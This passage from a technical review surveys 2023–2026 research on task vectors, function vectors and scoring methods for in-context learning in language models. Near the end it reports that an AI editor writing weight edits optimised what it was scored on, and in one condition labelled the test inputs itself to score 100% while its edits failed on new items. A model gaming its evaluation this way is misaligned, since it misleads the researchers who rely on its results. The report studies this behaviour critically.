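Counting and multi-part answers require more of the model after the arrow. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) found trouble even with one-token answers when the rule was arbitrary. One task labels strings of more than five characters 1 and the rest 0, as in "cat is 0. monkeys is 1. dog is". A single pair such as France and Paris can identify the capital task, but no single pair can show where the length boundary lies. If a task vector amounts to about one demonstration, as Dong and colleagues conjectured, it should fail here too.

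Zheng and colleagues compared a global task vector, the state at the last "is", with local task vectors, the states at the answers ("0", "1", "Beijing"). They put the global vector into a prompt containing only a query, and the local vectors into a prompt with other demonstrations and random labels, where each vector replaced the state at one label. These are some of the results for LLaMA-7B at the best layer.

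| Task | Real demonstrations | Global, one prompt | Global, averaged over prompts | Local, one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of simple strings | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Length of random strings | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Whether y ≥ x in a pair (x, y) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Country to capital | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Antonyms | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Person to religion | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

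Guessing between 0 and 1 would score 0.50, so on the length tasks the local vectors restored only about half of the demonstrations' gain over chance. When the task was to compare two numbers, they restored less than a third.

Part of the local vectors' advantage may also come from the prompts. The prompt for the local vectors contains zeros and ones, which indicates the possible answers. The prompt for the global vector contains no labels, and when that vector failed, the model often answered with something other than a zero or one, which counted as an error. Testing the global vector in the prompt with random labels would show how much of the gap is due to the format.

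Other evidence for a difference does not depend on this comparison. Zheng and colleagues erased the states at the answers in ordinary prompts. On capitals, accuracy held up until the states at every answer were erased, whereas on string length it fell gradually with each erasure. One would expect this if each capital repeats the same information while each labelled string adds information about the boundary.

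Local vectors worked best in layers 6 to 10 and global ones in layers 12 to 15, so for capitals, information probably collects at each answer first and then at the end of the prompt. In the length task, removing the directions that encode a string's length from the answer positions hurt performance badly in early layers but had little effect from about layer 13. Zheng and colleagues think this indicates that the later states hold a more abstract form of the rule. Alternatively, most of the relevant information may already have reached the final token by then, in which case changing the earlier positions would no longer matter.

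The division between knowledge and categorisation is not strict. Vicuna-7B, a LLaMA model with further training on conversations, scored 0.80 on comparing two numbers with the averaged global vector, but only 0.57 with eight real demonstrations. Comparing numbers is a familiar operation, so the vector may have identified a rule the model already had. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of vector works for every task and model, and say they don't know why.

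### Prompts that mix several tasks

In all these experiments, the demonstrations followed one rule, even if the rule had several parts. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) mixed demonstrations of different tasks in one prompt. One prompt for Llama-3 70B contained 80 sums in random order, 20 each with answers in numerals, English words, French words and Spanish words. The query, "91 + 83", did not indicate which kind of answer to give.

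An even division would have given each correct answer a probability of 0.25. The model gave 0.52 to the numeral and 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11 to the three languages. Together these make up 98% of the total, so the model had hardly any doubt about the sum, only about the form of the answer. Xiong and colleagues describe such results with a weighted sum over tasks:

P(answer | prompt) ≈ Σ P(answer | task, prompt) · P(task | prompt)

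The first factor is how likely the answer is if the model performs a given task, and the second is how strongly the prompt suggests that task. The models favoured some tasks over others, whereas all four would count equally if the second factor simply matched each task's share of the demonstrations. GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the capital when a country's capital, its continent and its name in uppercase were equally frequent in the prompt. No model gave much probability to the last letter of a word when first letters were also among the tasks.

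A small model that Xiong and colleagues trained from scratch came closer to the proportions in the prompt. Each of its training prompts contained a single task, such as picking out the second or the sixth character of a string. When a prompt contained equal numbers of examples of these two tasks, the model assigned about half of the probability to each answer. This behaviour therefore does not require training on mixed prompts. Among Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones generally ranked more of the correct answers near the top and followed the proportions more closely.

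In Llama-3 8B, the task vector from a mixed prompt lay between the vectors for the separate tasks, at a position that depended on the mixture. Xiong and colleagues then made such blends themselves:

v = λ·v(1) + (1 − λ)·v(2)

Injecting the blended vector v made both answers likely, and changing λ shifted the balance between them. However, the model gave more probability to irrelevant answers than it did with mixed demonstrations, and the balance followed λ less closely.

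Case swapping is also a mixture of two rules, but the query determines which one applies. If its task vector is a blend of this kind, both "a" and "A" should be near the top of Llama-7B's ranking, which would be easy to check.

After generating the first token of the answer, the model tends to continue with a single task, so a mixed prompt does not produce several complete answers at once.

### Interventions that change with the query

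An update that depends on the query might be able to choose between rules if a fixed blend cannot. Using Llama-3.1-8B, Kwon and colleagues compared their linear map with simpler and more complex ways of predicting the shift that demonstrations cause. They averaged the scores over eight text-classification datasets.

| Update | Accuracy | Mismatch with real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| The same vector for every query | 55.72% | 0.694 |
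| Linear map of the query's hidden state | 75.21% | 0.147 |
| Small two-layer network | 77.74% | 0.132 |

The mismatch is the average divergence between the model's label probabilities with the update and with real demonstrations, so lower is better. The model scored 63.48% with neither demonstrations nor an update, and 82.66% with demonstrations. A constant vector lowered the score, while the linear map recovered well over half of the gain from demonstrations.

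The gap of almost 20 points is due more to where the vector is added than to a general weakness of fixed vectors. Kwon and colleagues add the update after the last layer, directly before the decoder. A constant added there changes each label's score by the same amount for every query, so it can correct a general tendency to answer "positive" but cannot help the model judge an individual review. Hendel and colleagues' vector is also the same for every query, but it is added in a middle layer, and the remaining layers can combine it with the query. On the same datasets it reached 70.75%, about five points below the linear map, and in LLaMA-2-13B it was ten points below.

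Good results with such a map also don't show that the model itself represents the task this way. Kwon and colleagues applied updates from Qwen-2.5-72B to the 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, and the smaller model's average accuracy rose from 73.57% to 80.00%. Those updates cannot describe how the smaller model had been using its demonstrations.

There is a stronger case that the method in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* describes the model, because its scaling factor w and added term b come from an exact formula for each head. The method applies the averages of w and b in every layer, at the prompt's fixed words, the query's tokens and the answer's tokens. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-8B, in percent.

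| Task | Eight demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Task operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 68.8 | 49.2 | 36.7 | 67.2 |
| Uppercase | 100.0 | 94.5 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Reversal | 67.2 | 9.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 |
| Removing duplicates | 76.6 | 9.4 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 90.8 | 73.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 |

Without help, the model scored zero on the first four tasks and 58.8% on the maths problems. The operators' advantage is small on uppercase and larger on translation. On reversal, where each part of the answer depends on a different part of the input, their advantage over the task vector is very large.

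The operators differ from the older vectors by rescaling head outputs and acting at many more positions. The researchers removed one difference at a time in Qwen3-4B to separate their effects. With only the fixed addition b, refitted to make up for the missing scaling factor, accuracy on translation, word forms and uppercase fell from near the level of real demonstrations to zero. They conclude that a fixed addition is not enough. But the ordinary task vector, which is also the same for every query, scored 92.2% on uppercase in the same model. The drop to zero therefore shows that adding a fixed quantity to every head in every layer fails, perhaps because small errors accumulate, but it does not rule out adding a fixed vector in one well-chosen place.

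The test of positions is more informative about the single-vector account. When the operators acted only on the fixed words of the prompt, such as the marker that introduces the answer, translation stayed at 67.2% and uppercase at 100%, but reversal dropped from 39.1% to 7.8% and removing duplicates from 17.2% to 9.4%. For the word mappings used in 2023, a few fixed positions hold nearly everything the operators can recover from the demonstrations. Reversal depends mostly on changes at the query's tokens, and removing duplicates on changes at the answer's tokens, where a vector at the final separator does not directly act.

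## Checking that a vector carries the intended mapping, 2026

Most of the studies so far judged a vector by how much accuracy it restored, but a vector can raise accuracy without carrying the intended mapping. It may carry a different rule that gives the same answer to some queries, or only the type of answer, so that the model names a city without determining which one is correct. Dong and colleagues saw a mild version of this in their bijection tasks, where the patched model often gave the right letter in the wrong case. In 2026, several experiments looked more closely at what models write when a vector steers them.

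### Twelve shifts of the calendar

The clearest warning comes from an August 2026 experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. Each task moved a month forward by a fixed number k, from 0 to 11. For k = 3, the demonstrations were pairs such as March → June and April → July. The experimenters used Todd and colleagues' method to extract one vector per shift. They tested whether the twelve vectors lie on a circle, as the months do inside language models, and found that they do not. One component common to all twelve vectors accounted for 80–95% of them, and the size of the shift appeared only as a correction to it.

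As a control, the experimenters also built vectors from prompts that used only some of the months. They kept the rule, the number of demonstrations and the extraction method the same. They then put the vectors through three tests:

1. **Competence.** The model has to perform the shift from demonstrations, on months held out of them. With no demonstrations it simply repeated the month, which is right only for k = 0, so the baseline was 1/12, or about 0.08.
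2. **Stability.** Vectors from two separate halves of the prompts have to point the same way. Their cosine similarity was about 0.98 for the full set of months and slightly higher, at least 0.99, for the restricted sets.
3. **Causal effect.** Adding the vector to a prompt without demonstrations has to raise accuracy. Even the worst set of vectors raised it from 0.08 to 0.26 and made the correct answer 3.3 times as likely.

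All the vectors passed, but those from four of the six sets of months mostly made the model name the month just before or after the query, whatever the size of the shift. With vectors built from the months September to December, 95% of the answers were adjacent months, split almost evenly between the month before and the month after.

The average hid this because an adjacent month is sometimes right, or nearly so. The correct answer is the next month for k = 1, the previous month for k = 11 and the same month for k = 0. If the vectors for these three shifts always work and the other nine never do, the average accuracy is

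(3 × 1 + 9 × 0) / 12 = 0.25

which is very close to the reported 0.26. A vector that picked one of the two neighbours at random on every shift would do much worse. It would be right half the time for k = 1 and k = 11 and never otherwise, which averages 0.08. So the vectors for the smallest shifts probably did keep some information about direction.

To expose the substitution, the experimenters left out k = 0, 1 and 11 and computed a margin over the other nine shifts:

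margin = share of answers naming the correct month − share naming an adjacent month

A margin of +1 means the vectors always perform the intended shift, and −1 means they always produce a neighbour. A margin near zero is ambiguous, because the two answers could be equally common or both rare.

| Months used in the prompts | Distinct months per prompt | Accuracy with demonstrations, weakest shift | Margin with the vector |
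|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| Nine | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

The model performed the weakest shift better when its prompts contained fewer months, yet the vectors extracted from those prompts were worse at carrying that shift. The model had evidently inferred the shift, but the vectors left out something it had used. None of the 672 settings of injection layer and strength produced a positive margin.

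The vectors failed even on months that their prompts had shown. When the query was one of the months from September to December, the vectors built from those months produced a neighbouring month every time. The experimenters attribute this to the low number of distinct inputs. They suggest that a few repeated pairs leave the rule underdetermined, so the vector defaults to a blend of "next item" and "previous item", both familiar tasks.

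The number of distinct months cannot be the whole explanation, since the two four-month sets had equally varied prompts but margins of −0.70 and −0.94. Prompts with fewer distinct months also repeat more pairs, and the experiment did not separate the two effects. It covered one model and one family of tasks, and only one extraction method gave usable results. With Hendel and colleagues' method, the margin was negative even when the prompts used all twelve months.

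Part of the trouble may lie in the task, because other evidence suggests that a fixed vector represents a shift by a set amount poorly. Skianis and Likas (2026) tried to write tasks permanently into the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. One of their baselines was a script that made the model add a constant task vector. It reached 85.5% on antonyms and 89.5% on capitals, but only 0.7% on adding 7 to a number. Giving the model 16 demonstrations of that task yielded 83.9%.

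The remedy takes little extra work because the injected outputs already exist. An experimenter can name the likeliest rival rule in advance, then compute the margin on queries where the two rules give different answers. For past tenses, the obvious rival is copying the input, so "go" is a useful query but "put" isn't, because its past tense is also "put". Reports of such experiments should also include the number of distinct inputs per prompt.

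Whether a vector passes also depends on how the threshold is set. The experimenters compared thresholds from random vectors with those from real vectors whose shift labels they had shuffled. The threshold from random vectors was about 150 times too low on two tests and 100 times too high on another. Shuffling is the fairer comparison because it preserves the large component that all the vectors share and tests only whether each vector matches its shift.

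### The right kind of answer

In the month experiment, the vector carried a rival rule that still depended on the query, but a vector can carry even less. When Adler and colleagues added a capital vector to GPT-2 Small, the model named a capital on all 120 test queries but got the right one only once. With demonstrations, GPT-2 got 54% of the capitals in the list right, so gaps in its knowledge of capitals explain only part of the failure.

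GPT-2 answered one of the 120 queries correctly, which is no better than guessing. The queries came from three splits of a 60-country list, each with 20 pairs used to build the vector and 40 held out for testing. Naming one of the 60 capitals at random would give about two correct answers. GPT-2 scored slightly lower, probably because it tended to output capitals from the extraction prompts, which are never correct for held-out countries.

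To test whether the vector merely stored those capitals, Adler and colleagues decoded the contribution of its most readable attention head and checked where words ranked among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Capitals from the extraction prompts had a median rank of 9, the held-out ones 37, and capitals from neither set 34. Unrelated words ranked around 21,000. The vector therefore promoted capitals in general, but it promoted those from the extraction prompts slightly more, which was enough to decide the top answer. The researchers call this a failure of binding, meaning that the model did not connect the category with the country in the query.

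They contrast this with Gemma-2-2B, in which they see no preference for answers from the extraction prompts. The decoded ranks support this only in part. On capitals, the seen answers still ranked higher, at a median of 23 against 52 for the held-out ones, although Gemma's vocabulary is five times as large. On past tenses, the held-out answers ranked higher, at a median of 1,550 against 3,028 for the seen ones. Each median is based on ten words. The steering results are better evidence of a difference, since the best capital vectors in Gemma-2 produced the right city about nine times in ten.

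Measuring both the share of answers of the right type and the share that are exactly right is enough to catch this fault. GPT-2 scored 100% on the first and 1% on the second, which would be hard to mistake for success. Tasks with few possible answers, such as those where the answer is a continent, also need the score from guessing for comparison.

### Causing a task and representing it

A vector may carry the right mapping but only for one kind of prompt. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using seven relations, including antonyms, past tenses, and cause and effect. Each relation appeared in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English.

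They chose attention heads in two ways. The first was activation patching, which gives the usual function vector. The second looked for heads whose output depends on the relation and not on the format:

1. Record one head's output on 50 prompts for each relation in each format, 1,050 in all.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of prompts.
3. Mark each pair 1 if both prompts use the same relation and 0 if they don't, whatever their formats.
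4. Score the head by the rank correlation between the similarities and the marks.

The researchers call the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads a concept vector. The two methods selected almost entirely different heads. Their top five had no heads in common in any of the four models. In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 5,120 heads, their top 100 had six in common, compared with about two expected by chance.

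Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Vectors from the same type of prompt had an average similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B, even across seven different relations. The separation remained when the multiple-choice prompts asked for the chosen word instead of its letter, so the form of the answer did not cause it.

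To see what each vector does, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three demonstrations of one relation and two of English-to-French translation. Given "salty", Llama 3.1 70B assigned a probability of 49% to the French translation "salé" and 2% to the antonym "sweet". They then added antonym vectors from each format.

| Antonym vector | Extracted from | Largest rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
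| Function vector | open English prompts | "sweet", +56 points |
| Function vector | open French prompts | "su", +31, apparently the start of "sucré" (sweet) |
| Function vector | multiple-choice prompts | an opening bracket, +53 |
| Concept vector | open English prompts | "sweet", +49 |
| Concept vector | open French prompts | "sweet", +54 |
| Concept vector | multiple-choice prompts | "sweet", +35 |

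The bracket is the start of an answer such as "(b)", so the function vector had carried the format of its source as well as the relation. An experimenter who tested it only on open-ended English prompts would have missed this. In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts also promoted French translations, so part of what they carry seems to be a general signal for a foreign language. That would help explain why GPT-J, steered with an English-to-French vector, translated "knight" and then kept writing in French.

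The stability of the concept vectors is less surprising than it looks in the table, because the researchers had selected the vectors' heads for stability across these same formats. A test using prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translation is more convincing. Concept vectors from English prompts still promoted the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" for "vivo", so they seem to strengthen the antonym relation while the prompt determines the language.

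However, concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without demonstrations, so they could amplify a relation already present in the prompt but not introduce one. Patching between formats also did not identify the concept-vector heads. Patching head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted open English prompts raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23, but three of the five most effective heads were already function-vector heads. In the opposite direction, the largest effect was 0.02, which is too small to show much about which heads matter.

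A later experiment by the same group suggests that the concept heads do have some causal role, although the task was very different from word mappings and the experiment removed heads rather than adding their outputs. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) removed heads from 17 models that had to complete abstract patterns such as AAABAAA → B. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 points more than removing random heads. Removing concept heads lowered it by up to 20.7 points more than removing random heads, but this required removing a larger share of the model.

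Nadaf's results seem at first to contradict the dependence on format. For 12 tasks and six models, Nadaf extracted vectors from one wording of a task and tested them on seven others. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on antonyms was 0.74 with both the original wording and the others. With the other wordings, accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.79 on past tenses and from 0.83 to 0.66 on translation into Spanish. Vectors transferred as well between styles, such as from "The opposite of X is" to "antonym(X) =", as within one style.

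The two results are compatible, because none of Nadaf's wordings was multiple-choice. Nearly all of them also named the task, so the vector did not have to supply the whole rule. With "The capital of X is" and similar prompts, unsteered Llama-3.1-8B gave the capital only 8% of the time. Its weights surely encode more capitals than that, so the vector may have worked partly by making the model answer immediately with a name.

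Nadaf's results are also a reason not to use cosine similarity as a test of function. Across 4,032 pairings of wordings and tasks, once the task was known, the similarity between two vectors explained at most about one percentage point of the variation in transfer. The month vectors were similar but had different effects, and even nearly orthogonal vectors can induce the same mapping.

The remedy is to test a vector in a format it did not come from. Skianis and Likas did this with their edited Qwen model. A frontier language model had written the edits, which reached 88.5% accuracy on the original format in the runs by Claude Fable 5.1. With a question-and-answer wording, accuracy fell to 13%, while ordinary demonstrations still gave 89%. Skianis and Likas attribute the drop mostly to the editor optimising what it was scored on. Of the 87 edits they read from the weights, 32 used units that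 respond only to a particular kind of prompt. When they announced that they would score four wordings, average accuracy across the four rose from 32% to 78%, and accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%.

They also found a case in which stored answers looked like a learned rule until the edits were tested on new items. In one condition, the editor received the test inputs without their answers, labelled them from its own knowledge and scored 100%. On new items, its edits for the two arithmetic tasks still scored 100%, but those for antonyms, capitals and translation scored between 0% and 17%.

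### Steering where decoding fails

Reading a vector's contents would be a more direct check than any of these, if it worked. Nadaf expected decoding to reveal correct answers inside models even where steering failed. Nadaf decoded the hidden states at each layer and counted a success if the first token of the right answer was among the ten most likely. Nadaf then sorted the 72 combinations of task and model into four groups, using a 10% accuracy threshold for both decoding and steering.

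| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Decoding works** | 58 | 3 |
| **Decoding fails** | 10 | 1 |

The expected failures were rare. The opposite result, where a vector worked but decoding found few of the correct answers, was more common. The most striking example was capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, where a vector added at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy with the best wording, but decoding found at most 5.6% of the capitals at any layer.

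Early layers may encode the answer in a form that the decoder cannot read. To test this, Nadaf trained a small correction for each layer, but 13 of the 14 gaps tested remained. A more flexible decoder, a two-layer neural network, recovered the answer in five of the ten cases in the table. On first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, for example, it reached 91%, compared with 8% for ordinary decoding.

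On object colours, the network put the right answer in its top ten 82–88% of the time, but an identical control network trained on randomly reassigned colours did at least as well, because a list of ten common colours covers most objects. Here again, a high decoder score can reflect the right type of answer rather than the exact answer. Nadaf counted a result only if it beat the control by at least five points, which ruled out the colour task on all six models.

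The gap between steering and decoding is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Nadaf decoded runs without a vector, so a low score may mean only that the unsteered model was not about to give the answer. On steered runs, decoding still found the capital at most 7.8% of the time. But decoding the last layer gives the model's next-token prediction. If the right capital's first token is so rarely in the top ten there, the model cannot begin 88% of its answers with that token.

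The difference in scoring rules is a likely explanation. Steering counted as successful if the capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the decoding test checked for the capital's first token immediately after the prompt. The model may have written a word or two before the city, or the test may have checked for the wrong version of the token, since "Paris" with and without a leading space are different tokens. Decoding the steered run at the position where the city appears would settle this.

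The same uncertainty applies to a difference Nadaf found between model families. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, adding the vector for object colours raised decoding accuracy from 1% to 92%. In Llama and Gemma, vectors barely changed the decoded words on the tasks where steering had worked without decoding. Nadaf infers that vectors write the answer into Mistral's hidden states but redirect the computation in the other two. The families may also differ in how soon they begin to answer.

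### Scoring and tokenisation

Many mapping studies score only the first token of an answer, or restrict the task to single-token answers. Both methods are convenient, but tokenisers split words differently, especially words in capitals. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) gives the example of "RUNNING", which is one token in Gemma-2, two in Llama 3 ("RUN" and "NING") and three in Mistral ("R", "UN" and "NING"). On an uppercasing task, a first-token score would require the whole word from Gemma-2 but only the letter R from Mistral. Restricting the task to single-token answers would leave a different list of words for each model.

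A fixed limit on answer length causes a related problem. "UNBELIEVABLY" takes five tokens in Gemma-2, six in Llama 3 and seven in Mistral. Nadaf allowed five new tokens on the uppercasing task, enough for Gemma-2 to finish this word but not for Llama 3 or Mistral. Mistral scored under 9% on that task, while Llama and Gemma scored 41–87%. Most short words would fit, so the limit can explain at most part of the difference.

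Matching the beginning of a word is even looser. In an appendix on six mapping tasks, *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026) describes a scorer that took the most likely next token, lowercased it and checked whether it began with the first three letters of the expected answer. That rule accepts "Bratislava" for "Brasília". It also accepts "walk" for "walked" and "cat" for "cats", so a model that only copies the query could score well on regular past tenses and plurals. It can also reject a correct answer whose first token has only two letters.

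On the capitalisation task, the same scorer gives full marks for returning "indigo" unchanged, because it ignores case. Razdan and Balamurugan point this out and add that its scores are not exact-match accuracies. They also warn that their comparison of plain vector addition with conceptors, which are matrices that filter a hidden state by direction, was uneven. Conceptors equalled or beat addition in 14 of 18 comparisons, but the search covered 24 combinations of settings at each layer for conceptors and only one for addition. Trying the same number of combinations for both methods, and choosing the settings on separate data, would remove that advantage.

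The main experiment, on chatbot traits such as flattery, tested which part of an intervention was responsible for its effect. The intervention combined a reference point, a scaling factor and a fitted filter. Removing only the filter changed 285 of 480 responses but made no clear difference to the targeted trait in any of the 12 settings. A vector method that also rescales or recentres hidden states needs the same kind of test before researchers attribute a mapping to its vector.

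Searching for the answer anywhere in the output avoids the prefix problem, but it can pass a model that only repeats the query, as when the query is "impossible" and the expected answer is "possible". The rule is weakest for first letters, because repeating "apple" always produces an "a". Nadaf used it for most tasks, including first letters, the task with the largest gap between steering and decoding.

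| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring only the first token | "R" counts as "RUNNING" | generate and compare the whole answer |
| Keeping only single-token answers | each model gets a different word list | use one list and allow longer answers |
| Setting one length limit for all models | "UNBELIEVABLY" is cut off | allow enough tokens for the longest answer |
| Matching the first three letters | "walk" counts as "walked" | match the full word |
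| Searching anywhere in the output | "impossible" counts as "possible" | match the complete first line |
| Ignoring case | "indigo" counts as "Indigo" | compare exact characters when case is part of the task |
| Accepting one answer only | a valid synonym counts as wrong | list the accepted variants before testing |

Skianis and Likas adopted several of these remedies. They let the model generate enough tokens for the longest answer, compared the entire first line and accepted a short list of variants. But their scorer still ignores case and accents. Ignoring case would make it useless for a capitalisation task, but does little harm here because none of their six tasks is one. Ignoring accents is riskier in French, where the scorer treats "salé" (salty) and "sale" (dirty) as the same answer.

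## Mappings that pretraining could not have supplied, 2025 to 2026

Success on country-to-capital prompts can't show that a model learned the mapping from the demonstrations in the prompt, because its training text already contained both the relation and the pairs.

A fair test needs a pattern that connects the demonstrations to the query but that the model cannot have met in training. Inventing the pairs does not by itself supply such a pattern. For example, if a prompt gives made-up capitals for made-up countries, the model can copy the answer when the query's own pair is in the prompt, but nothing determines the answer when that pair is missing.

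### Ciphered inputs

The abstract labels that Pan and colleagues used in 2023 left the inputs readable, so a model could still recognize film reviews and guess what the labels were for. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) kept the labels and disguised the inputs. They replaced part of the vocabulary using a fixed random key, so that "school", for example, became "apple" wherever it occurred. The key is one-to-one and therefore reversible, but "apple" need not become "school" in return, as it would have to in the bijection tasks.

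As a control, they disguised the same tokens but drew a new random replacement at every occurrence, which leaves no key to discover. If h is the original mapping from text to label and c is the cipher, the correct mapping for a disguised text x′ is

g(x′) = h(c⁻¹(x′))

Pretraining may well have supplied h, but only the demonstrations can reveal c. With the random replacements, c⁻¹ doesn't exist.

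Models handle common words better than rare ones, so Fang and colleagues divided tokens into ten frequency bands and replaced each token with another from its own band. They also chose demonstrations that contained some of the query's disguised tokens, because a model cannot work out a substitution it has never seen. The table gives accuracy in percent with 20 demonstrations, first for the irreversible cipher and then for the reversible one.

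| Dataset and share of vocabulary disguised | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (50%) | 58.3 / 63.1 | 69.0 / 73.5 | 67.7 / 72.7 | 70.5 / 74.2 |
| Amazon reviews (60%) | 64.7 / 72.3 | 72.6 / 77.9 | 77.2 / 80.2 | 80.8 / 85.0 |
| Choosing a sentence's ending (30%) | 29.7 / 31.9 | 52.8 / 62.3 | 25.9 / 26.1 | 37.1 / 36.6 |
| Resolving a pronoun (10%) | 53.7 / 55.5 | 61.3 / 62.5 | 53.4 / 53.1 | 63.5 / 63.5 |

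Gemma scored 85.0% on Amazon reviews, but it scored 80.8% in the control, where there was no key to find. Much of the vocabulary was still readable, and one word such as "great" can be enough to label a review. Subtracting the control score removes what the model gained from readable words, the format and the possible labels, so the 4.2-point gap is a better measure of learning than the accuracy.

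Scores were higher with the reversible cipher in 13 of the 16 comparisons, and the average gap across all 16 was about 3.3 points. For Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon reviews, the gap grew from 4.7 points with five demonstrations to 10.1 with 50. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was more accurate than the 8B model with both ciphers, but its gap was not consistently larger. This fits poorly with the earlier finding that larger models learn better from abstract labels, although a comparison of two sizes provides little evidence.

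A gap can also arise without deciphering. If "love" always becomes "today", then "today" will tend to appear in positive reviews, and a model can link it to the label "positive" without connecting it to "love". Selecting demonstrations that share disguised tokens with the query makes this easier. The model would still have learned from the prompt, but it would have learned a link between a word and a label rather than the key. Using each disguised token equally often in positive and negative demonstrations would remove this shortcut.

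The sentence-ending task has a different problem. In one example from the paper, "piano" becomes "titled" in both the question and its possible endings, so the connection between them remains visible. Replacing each occurrence separately at random would break that connection, which could lower accuracy even in a model that learned nothing from the demonstrations. Qwen's gap of 9.5 points, the largest in the table, comes from this task. Encoding the query with a different key from the demonstrations would preserve the connections within the query, but the key used in the demonstrations would not help decode it.

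Fang and colleagues also looked for signs of deciphering inside Llama 3.1 8B. They gave 30 common words fixed substitutes and, just before each occurrence, compared how highly the model ranked the original and the substitute as the next word. After several occurrences, the deeper layers favoured the substitute. Random replacements showed no such trend. However, a model may expect a word again because the prompt keeps repeating it. Comparing the substitute's hidden state with that of the original word would be a more direct test. Fang and colleagues call the trend weak and accept that perhaps no test can fully separate learning from retrieval, since all learning draws on some prior knowledge.

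### Small transformers trained on known tasks

It is hard to be certain that a mapping is new to a large pretrained model. Training a small model from scratch removes that doubt because the researchers choose every training task. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences made up of ten possible states. Each sequence came from one of K Markov chains, which are tables giving the probability of each next state for every current state. The K tables were fixed before training, and the test included sequences from new tables.

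A model can predict these sequences in two ways. It can identify which training chain produced the sequence and retrieve that chain's table from its weights, or it can count what has followed the current state so far. If state 7 has followed state 3 six times out of eight, counting gives state 7 a 75% probability after the next state 3. Retrieval needs less context but fails on a new chain. Each method also has a cruder version that uses only how often each state occurs, which makes four strategies.

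Gibson and colleagues found a different circuit for each strategy. The counting circuit is a form of induction head that finds every earlier occurrence of the current state and averages over the states that followed. The retrieval circuit encodes each neighbouring pair of states, averages the results into a task vector φ, and decodes that vector together with the current state:

φ = average of λ(previous state, next state) over the sequence

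prediction = ψ(current state, φ)

The first feed-forward block computes λ and the second computes ψ. When the researchers moved φ from a sequence generated by chain B into one generated by chain A, the model's predictions followed chain B.

The number of training chains determined whether models ended up using the counting circuit or retrieval. With fewer than about 94 chains, models moved to retrieval without developing the full counting circuit. With more, the counting circuit formed first and handled new chains well, but further training could still replace it with retrieval. Beyond an estimated 7,000 chains, it no longer could, apparently because the model was unable to store and decode so many tables. The lower threshold roughly doubled when the researchers slowed the counting circuit's development, and rose about tenfold when they sped up retrieval by telling the model which chain it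 was seeing.

A model could therefore pass a test on a new task at one checkpoint and fail it later, while its performance on the training tasks kept improving.

In the same study, a simplified network that could not form an induction head used a task-vector circuit to predict new chains almost optimally when there were enough training chains and the vector had about 100 numbers or more, one for each possible transition. In the full transformers that had memorised their chains, the vector seemed instead to encode which chain was likely. Finding a task vector is therefore not evidence of task recognition, because the vector can identify a stored task or hold statistics of a new one.

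*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* used Markov chains, biased dice and linear regression to test whether one model can both retrieve known tasks and solve new ones. Three main tasks supplied 90% of the training sequences, and a varying number of minor tasks supplied the rest. Models trained with few minor tasks mostly retrieved known tasks, while those trained with many could also solve new ones. On the new tasks, these models' hidden states lay almost entirely outside the space spanned by the main tasks' vectors.

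The researchers then removed one of two subspaces from the hidden states in the middle layers. The first was the space of the main task vectors. The second was a small subspace orthogonal to it, found by optimisation on separate data from the minor tasks. The table shows how much of the benefit of context each intervention destroyed. Values above 100% mean that the model did worse than without context.

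| Training data | Task-vector space removed: main tasks | Task-vector space removed: new tasks | Other space removed: main tasks | Other space removed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Surprisingly, removing either space left the ability that depends on the other almost intact. Removing random directions instead of the second space destroyed only 2–3% of the benefit on new tasks. The right angle between the two spaces is not a finding, because the search imposed it.

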